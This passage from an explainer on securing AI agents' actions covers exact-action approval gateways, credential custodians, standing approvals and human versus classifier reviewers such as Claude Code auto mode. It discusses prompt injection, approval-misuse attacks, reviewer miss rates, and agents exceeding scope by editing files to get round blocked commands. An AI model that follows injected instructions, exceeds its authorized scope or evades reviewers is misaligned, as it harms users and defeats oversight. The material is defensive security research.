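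The test had 24 scenarios, 13 of which involved a web page designed to cause an action the user had not intended. Without any prompt, the harmful action went through in 78% of trials. A prompt based on the button's label lowered this only to 72%, and the card lowered it to zero. The agents completed 78% of ordinary tasks with the card, nearly as many as the 80% they completed without any prompt.

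A simple program played the user and refused every action that carried a warning, so the zero shows that the software flagged the right actions but not that people would have refused them. Irshad and colleagues also tested only one browser agent. In the running example, the card's last check would notice a switch from Alice to Bob but could miss a switch from the summary to the full report, because the file is not among the details that the software rereads. The warning could also appear needlessly, for example if the analyst wrote "send it to our partner contact" without giving Alice's address.

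### Approval from a separate device

The system in *Approve What, Exactly?*, called ASU (Agent Step-Up), adds a signature from the approver's phone. Suppose the company places an ASU gateway in front of its mail server. The summary would then go out like this:

1. The report agent sends the gateway its call. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, stores it and computes its fingerprint.
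2. The company's policy requires approval, so the gateway gives the agent only an ID for the pending request.
3. The analyst opens the gateway's page on a phone and sees a card with the document and every recipient. The agent's explanation is in a collapsed box that the gateway labels as untrusted.
4. The analyst approves with a passkey, a login key that the phone holds. The passkey signs the fingerprint, the approval's ID and a one-time value.
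5. The agent returns with the ID. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the call it stored in step 1. If the agent supplies different arguments this time, the gateway refuses.

Because the gateway runs its stored copy, nothing the agent does after the approval can alter the call.

Kodathala and colleagues used a program that checks security protocols to prove that ASU runs only what the user approved, and at most once per approval. The first proof assumes that the user decides based on the card and not the agent's explanation, that only the phone's owner can register the first passkey, and that the approval page accurately shows what the user is signing. The last assumption is necessary because a passkey signs whatever data the page sends, without showing that data to the user.

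They also ran 27,108 scripted trials and 609 test cases from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for misled agents. In the scripted trials, they tried four ways of misusing an approval after the user had given it. All four succeeded in every trial where the approval named only a session, and none succeeded against ASU.

The AgentDojo cases tested what happens when the agent's description is false. A simulated approver who compared the card with the task let through 54% of harmful actions when the agent had written the card, but 3% with the gateway's card. A simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen let through 54% with either card. Removing the explanation from the gateway's card reduced this to 5%, so companies should consider leaving it out.

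Fifteen language models also acted as approvers. They refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

A card that trusted software displayed on the agent's own machine worked as well as one on the phone, since no test tampered with that machine's screen. The argument for the phone is that it still works if someone takes over the agent's machine, and that an outsider can verify the passkey's signature later. Kodathala and colleagues had no human participants, so they did not test whether people read such a card. ASU also limits how many requests an agent can make, but agents that sent many requests still got a harmful one past a simulated approver in 45% to 60% of trials.

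The same study found that many common agent runtimes, the programs that run an agent's loop and pause it for approval, do not tie approvals to exact actions. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes and could measure this tie in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed in part, and four could run something other than what the person had approved. OpenAI's Agents SDK rejects a resumed run whose arguments have changed, while LangGraph runs whatever arguments are in the saved state when work resumes. In five mechanisms, an approved call could run twice if someone restored an earlier saved state. A company can still use one of these runtimes to pause the agent, but a gateway or the mail server should then compare the fingerprints.

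MCP's Python software development kit passed because the arguments stay on the server while the user decides. However, the server also writes the approval prompt, and nothing ensures that the prompt is complete. In one test, the prompts for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another were identical.

### A custodian for the credentials

An exact approval has little value if the agent already holds a token that lets it send any mail. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, mentioned earlier, which leaves the credential with a custodian instead of the agent.

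To send the summary, the report agent would propose "send this version of `summary-7` to Alice". The analyst reviews the proposal on a personal device and signs a grant containing the operation's hash and a one-time value from the custodian. The custodian checks the grant, uses the mail credential and returns only the result to the agent. If the agent has followed the line about Bob, it can propose a message to Bob but has no credential to send it.

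The grant also gives the custodian the key that unlocks the mail credential, which the custodian stores in encrypted form. The key comes from the analyst's device with each approval, so someone who stole the custodian's files would not obtain a usable credential. ASU's gateway, in contrast, holds its credentials itself.

Yu and colleagues define seven security properties for such systems, including that each approval covers one specific operation and that a compromised agent never exposes the credential. They prove that SUDP has six of them. The seventh, protecting the unlocked credential while it is in the custodian's memory, requires special hardware. They also rated ten other approaches, including password vaults and systems for delegating authority to agents, and found that none fully tied an approval to one operation by their strict definition. The vaults and similar tools tend to keep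 the credential away from the agent without asking the user about each operation, whereas the delegation systems record the user's authority but leave a reusable credential with the agent.

SUDP adds less than a millisecond to each call, but its security claims are supported by proofs rather than experiments. It also doesn't specify how the user's device should display the operation, so a company would still need a trustworthy card like ASU's.

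### An authorization object for one task

In A2A, an approval can end in a credential for another agent, as when the analyst lets the reviewing agent read record 12. The protocol does not define what that credential covers. AGNTCY has published an example of an object that could fill this gap. With values for record 12, it would look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://identity.company.example",
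  "sub": "analyst@company.example",
  "exp": 1796662800,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "(fingerprint of the agent's key)" },
  "act": {
    "sub": "reviewing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "report-agent" }
  },
  "a2a": { "taskId": "review-31", "contextId": "partner-report" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "agentic_task",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "locations": ["https://records.company.example"],
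    "datatypes": ["record:12"]
  }]
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The service that issued the object |
| `sub` | The person whose authority the agent is using |
| `exp` | The time at which the object expires, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `cnf` | The key that the agent must prove it holds, so that a stolen copy of the object is useless without the key |
| `act` | The agent now acting, with the agent that gave it the work nested inside |
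| `a2a` | The A2A Task for which the authority is valid, and the group of related work it belongs to |
| `authorization_details` | The permitted action, the server where it may happen and the resource it may affect |

In AGNTCY's own example, about restarting a payment service, the object expires 30 minutes after the agent pauses to ask for approval. The analyst's original goal, a report for Alice, is left out on purpose because the records server could not check a call against ordinary prose.

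This object is still a proposal, and a working group is writing the rules for its format and for how servers should validate it. The rules will also need to cover reuse, because the example doesn't limit the number of uses and the reviewing agent might read record 12 many times before the object expires. The example also lacks a hash of the content, which matters little for reading a record but would matter for sending a summary.

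### One approval for several calls

If every approval covered only one call, an agent that reads 12 records could interrupt the analyst 12 times. A single prompt listing all 12 calls can replace those interruptions without losing precision, because the software can compute one fingerprint for the whole list. This works only if the calls are known in advance. For work that recurs or changes along the way, the approval has to describe calls that do not exist yet.

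Most hosts have an "always allow" button, which gives a very broad approval. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to email a financial report. A user who chooses "Always Allow" permits every later email through that tool, with any attachment and to any recipient. Some hosts can limit the permission to one project folder, but this only determines when the agent may use the tool without asking, so a search tool the user approved for a sales project can still search the rest of the disk.

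If Alice receives a summary every week, the company could choose among these approvals:

| Approval | Prompts for four summaries | What else could go out without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| This version, to Alice, once | 4 | Nothing |
| Up to four files from the `partner-summaries` folder, to Alice, this month | 1 | An unfinished or misfiled document from that folder |
| Any document, to Alice | 1 | The full report |
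| Always allow `send_summary` | 1 | Any document, to anyone, with no end date |

The last two approvals give away far more than the second but save no further prompts.

Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program between the host and its MCP servers that offers such intermediate choices. It describes each call by a boundary with four parts:

$$\varphi = \langle l_i, l_o, \tau, E \rangle$$

Here $l_i$ is where the input comes from, $l_o$ is where the output goes, $\tau$ is how sensitive the data is, and $E$ is the set of effects, such as reading or deleting. A call can run without a prompt if $\varphi \sqsubseteq \varphi'$ for some boundary $\varphi'$ that the user has already approved, meaning each part of the call lies within the corresponding part of the approval. Otherwise ConLeash prompts the user and offers several wider boundaries to choose from. Users can also set rules that no approval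 can override, such as never sending files from outside a project folder to outsiders.

On 984 recorded sequences of calls to real MCP servers, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls run without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond what the user had approved. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls. In a 16-person study, participants chose a limited "always allow" 3.5 times as often as the comparison system's unlimited version. People may therefore use standing approvals more when they are safer, which makes it more important to set their limits well. Li and colleagues built the main benchmark themselves and did not consider malicious MCP servers.

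ASU's standing approvals are stricter. If a user ticks "allow similar" on a card, later calls may change only an amount, up to a cap, and free text, up to a length limit. Every other argument, including the recipient, must match the approved call. Each standing approval applies to one tool in one session, with an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. This would suit a series of payments to one supplier, but not Alice's weekly summaries, because each is a new document.

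A standing approval also increases the harm a careless answer can do. Kodathala and colleagues tested attempts to use an earlier approval for a new recipient. When a simulated approver read the card but sometimes missed details, the option to allow similar calls reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 20% to 0%. When the simulated approver often approved without reading, the option raised that share from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later calls.

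Standing approvals suit frequent operations that are easy to undo, but each message to another company should normally need its own approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow (2026)* points out that separately approved actions can still add up to something the user had forbidden. The company therefore also needs controls that follow data from one step to the next.

### When the tool changes after approval

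A standing approval covers a tool by name, but the operator of the MCP server can change what that tool does. The NSA warns that a server users already trust can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without anyone approving the change, and often without users knowing. A service that was harmless when they approved it could later read sensitive material. Even a well-intentioned change could expose data. Developers might improve `send_summary` by attaching the source records to every message, and an old "always allow" would then release those records to Alice.

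One remedy is to give each tool definition a version number and a signature. In Zhou and Zhang's ETDI system, the tool's provider signs each version of a definition and declares the permissions that the tool needs. A host can store the version that the user approved and compare it with the one the server offers later. If they differ, the host should suspend any standing approvals for the tool, show the user what has changed and ask again. The record for Alice's summary includes `tool_version` so that the approval becomes void if the tool is updated after the analyst approves but before the message is sent.

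Asking users to approve a tool again after every spelling correction in its description would soon annoy them. A company could let its administrators review minor updates and ask users again only when a tool's arguments, permissions or destinations change. ASU's gateway adds a further safeguard by keeping its own list of the arguments each tool accepts. If the mail server's developers added a `cc` field to `send_summary`, the gateway would reject any call that used the field until someone updated the list.

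A signature covers only the tool's definition, so it stays valid if the developers change the program behind the tool without changing the definition. If the company runs the server, it can require a review before each new release is used. If the server is run by an outside operator, the company depends on that operator to publish a new version whenever the tool's behavior changes.

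## How well people and automated reviewers catch harmful actions

Tying an approval to an exact operation does not help if the reviewer approves a harmful one, so the protection also depends on how often the reviewer refuses harmful actions.

Since spring 2026, the reviewer of an agent's actions has increasingly been a second language model instead of a person. Either can make two kinds of error. A miss lets a harmful action through, and a false block stops a legitimate one. Both rates matter, because a reviewer that blocks everything has no misses. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer.

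### One dangerous command per tester

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an August post that explains why the company was replacing most permission prompts with automated review. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, but the dangerous command never ran.

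The testers refused it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
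| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone let 116 dangerous commands through. If every command had also needed a tester's approval, 110 would still have passed, so this second check would have stopped only six more.

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop may reflect approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many, or it may reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who answered 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start. Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

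The 13.6% rate may not apply to developers in general. The testers had no stake in the project, and a developer whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made the testers more careful than usual. Their expertise is also unclear. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, but the chart caption reproduced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) calls them paid developers.

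The post also omits how often the classifier wrongly blocked safe commands in the experiment, so readers cannot tell how much legitimate work it would have blocked at the 89% catch rate. Anthropic sells the product and chose what to publish. Willison, a software developer who often writes about AI security, accepted that confirmation fatigue is real but pointed to the 11% of commands the classifier missed and asked for more independent confirmation.

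But these objections don't easily explain such a wide gap. Even if a personal stake had tripled the rate at which testers caught dangerous commands, the classifier would still have caught more than twice as many as the testers.

### What people do with prompts in daily use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A more informative figure is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, so users can compare it with what they wanted. Some of those rejections may only express a preference for another method, so the figure shows that people engage with plans but doesn't measure how often they catch harmful ones.

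Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners about their habits in 18 interviews and then a survey. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a figure Salerno and colleagues think is probably too low. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

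People at least intend to treat some requests more cautiously than others. In the same survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly everyone was more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 61.7% said they would never let an agent see sensitive data.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, hypothesizes that people review requests less closely as the number of requests in a session grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models one consequence by assuming that every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Beyond a certain point, sending more actions to the reviewer makes the system less safe, because less attention is left for the dangerous ones. This result comes from modeling, without human participants, but it fits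 Anthropic's session data. In the running example, the message to Alice is the most important action to review, but it would be the analyst's fourteenth prompt, after 12 record reads and the filing of the report.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or could have done so. Missing or ineffective user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt did not reveal what the command would do (some reports belong to both groups). For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

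Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts lead users to allow everything. Their sample can support that explanation, but it can't show how often users miss harmful actions, because people rarely report the ones they stopped in time. Flaws in the agent programs' own safeguards contributed to twice as many reports, 218, so better reviewers would not have prevented all the damage. Zhong and colleagues propose holding back file changes and letting the user review the actual result at the end.

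### What a reviewer needs to see

Better approval prompts help people catch harmful requests, according to the user study in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests would have violated the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user lets the agent send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file it built from raw invoice rows. The recipient and the file name both look fine.

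Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. The last, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, states the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending action, with links to the evidence:

| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
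| The user's original instructions and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged by the Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and it is uncertain whether arranging them helped further. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the Ledger than with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Only 20 people used each interface. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface.

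Volunteers took twice as long per decision with the Ledger as with the plain prompt, and they turned down more legitimate requests. Half of the requests they saw were harmful, which gave them good reason to stay alert. An office worker who meets one bad request a month would probably do worse than 24.2%. For Alice's summary, the study suggests showing the analyst's original restriction beside the attachment and the sources the agent made it from. This requires a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from.

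In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. The prompts used plain language and named the data, recipient or amount.

Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached. For a second group, a model let eight routine actions run and sent participants the other ten, including all seven that overreached. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so removing almost half of the prompts did not make people more careful in a session this short.

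A third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to make most decisions when the agent tried to act, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so comparisons with it are less reliable than the comparison between the first two groups.

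Of the 34 participants in the first group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% let it read recent bank transactions and 21% let it announce their trip publicly. Yan counted the call as overreach because the task did not require it, but many people would welcome it, so part of the "missed" overreach may reflect what participants wanted. That also makes it hard to compare the 59.6% with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, where the planted commands were plainly dangerous.

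### How an automated reviewer works

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on March 24, 2026 and to all Claude Code users on July 10, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design. Its developers tuned the reviewer mainly for two kinds of trouble: an overeager agent that goes further than the user would approve, and an agent that misjudges what an action will affect. A proposed action goes through these steps:

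1. Reading and searching files needs no review. Neither does anything that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would permit arbitrary code.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run without review, because developers can inspect them through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, goes to the classifier, a separate language model. Its first stage answers only yes or no, and it leans toward blocking.
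4. If the first stage objects, a second stage considers the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. This clears most false alarms.
5. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running unattended, it stops.

The classifier starts with more than 20 rules on what to block, such as mass deletion, disabling logs and sending internal data outside. Users can add rules and name the systems they trust. By August, Anthropic had also added "hard denies", actions that the classifier should block even when the user asks for them, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who still wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

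The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Otherwise, the agent's explanations could persuade the classifier to approve a harmful action, and instructions in a retrieved document could manipulate it. A separate filter scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

This works well when a document contains an instruction to copy in Bob. The classifier receives the analyst's request for a message to Alice and the agent's call to write to Bob, but not the document, and the mismatch is enough to refuse the call. But if the analyst had only written "send it to our partner contact", the classifier would receive Alice's address without the directory entry it came from, so it could not determine whether the agent had looked the address up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in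 exchange for resistance to prompt injection.

When an agent in Claude Code gives work to a subagent, the classifier checks the instruction before it is sent, because the subagent's own reviewer would treat it as a request from the user. The classifier also reviews the subagent's actions before the results return, and attaches a warning if something looks wrong. It could not review the actions of a reviewing agent reached through A2A, because it has no access to that agent's tool calls.

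In April, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) introduced a comparable system at OpenAI in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. When it needs to cross that boundary, a second agent decides in place of the user, but the limits stay the same. The second agent approves around 99% of the requests it reviews, so the 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users does not by itself prove that they are careless.

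### Error rates at launch

Anthropic tested the first version of the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | Safe actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overeager behavior | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

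The second stage removes most of the false blocks but lets more harmful calls through. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 calls are harmful. At the launch rates, the classifier would stop about eight of them and let two through, and it would also block about 40 safe calls. Most blocks would be mistakes, even though only 0.4% of safe calls are blocked. Developers can tolerate this because the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

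The 17% is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

### Outside tests and unstated limits

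Outside researchers also found the largest errors in questions of consent. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the scope. One reason is that the classifier does not check edits inside the project folder, and agents often edited a file there to get the same effect when the expected command was unavailable. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues point out that their tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the result does not contradict the 17% that Anthropic measured on its own data.

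In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from China's Alibaba. Claude Code's automated reviewer approved 54% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of authorized ones. Codex's approved 93% and blocked 10%, and Qwen Code's approved 80% and blocked 31%. The results showed no statistically significant evidence that the reviewers could distinguish out-of-scope actions from authorized ones on these tasks.

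The reason was mostly missing information. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the answer key permits deleting only the user's own files. Nobody had told the agent or the reviewer about that limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only limits of this unstated kind. Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the limits to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

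| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Authorized actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

(The "before" figures differ from the earlier ones because the reviewers don't always decide the same way twice.)

Using a stronger reviewer model helped much less. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more harmful actions than before. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model declined to answer in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. Its false blocks rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, so the drop in misses is misleading on its own.

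The agents also behaved better when the limits were stated, proposing no out-of-scope action in 384 new runs. However, Yang and colleagues took the stated limits from the answer key, and an ordinary user will forget some limits or state them wrongly.

Codex's reviewer had another weakness that clearer instructions did not fix. In one run, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because they seemed small or reversible. A company that wants to block every action that lacks authorization should put that rule in a policy engine rather than leave the decision to a model's judgment.

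Two tests Anthropic arranged with outside firms had better results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks and shared some of them so Anthropic could strengthen the classifier. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure includes the attacks Anthropic had seen. Among the attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

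None of Trajectory Labs' 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of how well the reviewer works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The effect of automated review is easier to see in Codex, where attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review.

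### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. It studied Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The share was higher for manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

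This evidence comes from real projects, where users did have something to lose, but Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random. People may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise that mode's share of harm even if they reviewed well. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode, that by itself would make the shares differ. The grader was a model, and the post does not report its error rate. The comparison makes it less likely that auto mode is much more dangerous than manual approval, but it can't show that auto mode caused the lower figure.

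### The default outside coding

On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive terminal sessions on every plan now start in auto mode from version 2.1.283, and manual approval is still available.

The change then spread beyond coding. In an October 22 update, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would receive an email before their organizations switched. An analyst using one of these apps may therefore see no approval prompt before a message goes to Alice, unless the company has required one.

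Anthropic says in its post that the published safety data covers only Claude Code. A command that wipes a disk looks dangerous to anyone who understands it, but in office work the harm more often depends on who receives a document and what the company has agreed with them. The post gives no error rate for such decisions, and tests by Yang and colleagues suggest that these decisions are difficult for a classifier to judge when nobody has stated the limits.

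### Which decisions people judge better

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues for keeping people involved. The review, published in May, covers 59 papers, 21 commercial or open-source agent systems and 26 security plugins. Fifteen of the 21 systems asked people to approve actions as they came up. Wang and colleagues counted none in which a model judged whether an action matched the user's intent, and took this as evidence that such judges were not reliable enough. That part of the argument is out of date, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both released such reviewers by the end of April.

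Wang and colleagues also make arguments that apply regardless of what companies sell. Only the user knows some of the information needed for a decision, and a model cannot infer it. Manipulation that works on one model may also work on the model guarding it. If the user writes a rule, such as one limiting the agent to a single folder, nothing has to be inferred. Wang and colleagues respond to the objection that models will soon be good enough by arguing that greater ability does not supply missing context. The results from Yang and colleagues support this, because stating the limits helped far more than using a stronger reviewer.

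Wang and colleagues concede that human approval currently works badly, and they found no design that protected users well while requiring little effort from them. They want fewer, better-chosen approval prompts, with models helping people express what they intend. The case for automated review also rests on the weakness of human approval, since people have limited attention and a classifier checks later commands as closely as earlier ones.

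Anthropic advises auto mode users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and its engineers say the classifier is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes some Anthropic customers who keep certain actions under human review. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each call by hand when a session touches production systems. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. These exceptions are more believable because Anthropic picked the customers to promote the product.

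Marking a decision as high-stakes does not make the reviewer careful. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the planted commands, even though these appeared high-stakes on the screen. No study here compares a classifier with experts who make a few important decisions on their own projects with the evidence in front of them, so the division of work between classifiers and people has to rest partly on judgment.

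People seem better placed to judge a plan, set the limits of a task, choose who may receive a document and decide whether a risk is worth taking, because these decisions depend on what they know and want. Automated reviewers are better at spotting a recognizably destructive command in a long series of routine ones. For some uses, the law also requires human oversight, even if an automated reviewer makes few errors.

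For Alice's report, the analyst would state the limits at the start, and a policy engine and an automated reviewer could handle every step before the message is sent. The analyst would then see one prompt showing the summary, the address and the sources. If the software could not determine what the summary was based on, the prompt should show that, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends for uncertain cases. The analyst could then check the text against the records before deciding.

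## Controlling where knowledge may travel

To show the analyst where the summary for Alice comes from, software has to track information from the records into the draft and then into the summary. Permission to read the records doesn't determine where their contents may go next, and checking each message's recipient isn't enough to control that.

In the invoice scenario from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the user lets the outside auditor receive only summary totals. The agent follows instructions injected into a vendor's note and copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. A policy engine that checks only this call would allow it, because the auditor is an approved recipient.

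The paper's term for this is "cumulative violation". A reviewer can recognize one only by relating the call to earlier steps, whereas a local violation, such as a message to Bob, is visible in the call itself. Tying the approval to an exact operation doesn't prevent a cumulative violation. The agent put the forbidden rows in the file before it asked for approval, so the file's hash will still match when the agent sends it.

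### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, anyone who controls one piece of text it reads may be able to make it send private data to an outsider.

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers describe this risk as a property of the whole session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. The report agent gets private data from the records server, reads untrusted text in retrieved documents and can send data out through the mail server. Each server's operator could still truthfully call its own tool harmless.

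One defense is for the host to block any call that could send data out, or ask for approval, once the agent has read untrusted content in a session. Tool hints can help identify the tools that reach outside systems, but the current four don't mark tools that read private data. The rule is also imprecise. Alice's report needs all three capabilities, so after the first retrieved document the analyst would have to approve every outgoing message, including one that only proposes a meeting time. A more precise control must account for what data each message contains.

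### Labels from source to exit

Information-flow control uses labels to track where data may travel. Denning formalized the approach in 1976, and *SPA* (2026) applies it to agents that keep working across many requests. *SPA* separates confidentiality rules, which keep sensitive data away from people who aren't allowed to read it, from integrity rules, which keep untrusted data from influencing actions that require trusted input.

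Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system built at Microsoft with the name Fides. Its basic method has three steps:

1. **Label data at the source.** Trusted code around each tool attaches a list of permitted readers to the result and marks it as trusted or untrusted.
2. **Carry the labels through each transformation.** If software combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result. The result is untrusted if either input is.
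3. **Check the labels at every exit.** Before a call sends data anywhere, the policy engine compares the data's permitted readers with the people who would receive it.

Let $S(x)$ be the people who may read data $x$, and $R$ the people who can read whatever goes through a certain channel, such as the recipients of an email or the members of a group chat. The rules for combining and sending data are then:

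$$S(xy) = S(x) \cap S(y), \qquad \text{send } x \text{ only if } R \subseteq S(x)$$

Suppose the finance and partner teams may both read record 11, but only the finance team may read record 12. Only the finance team may then read a paragraph based on both records, so the agent must not file it in a folder that the partner team can open.

Fides can also allow a consequential call only if the agent's decision to make it was based solely on trusted data, which stops an injected instruction from triggering the call. The check on readers alone limits the damage from prompt injection but does not prevent it, because an agent that follows an injected instruction can still send data, but only to people entitled to read it.

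Both checks depend on correct labels. In Mouzouni's prototype, a misconfigured connector had marked personnel files as readable by sales staff, and careful tracking would only have spread the incorrect label.

### What a new document inherits

For documents, the tracking follows a lineage rule. A new document inherits the ancestry of everything the agent used to make it. In the notation of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, if the agent writes document $z'$ from inputs $z_1$ to $z_k$, then

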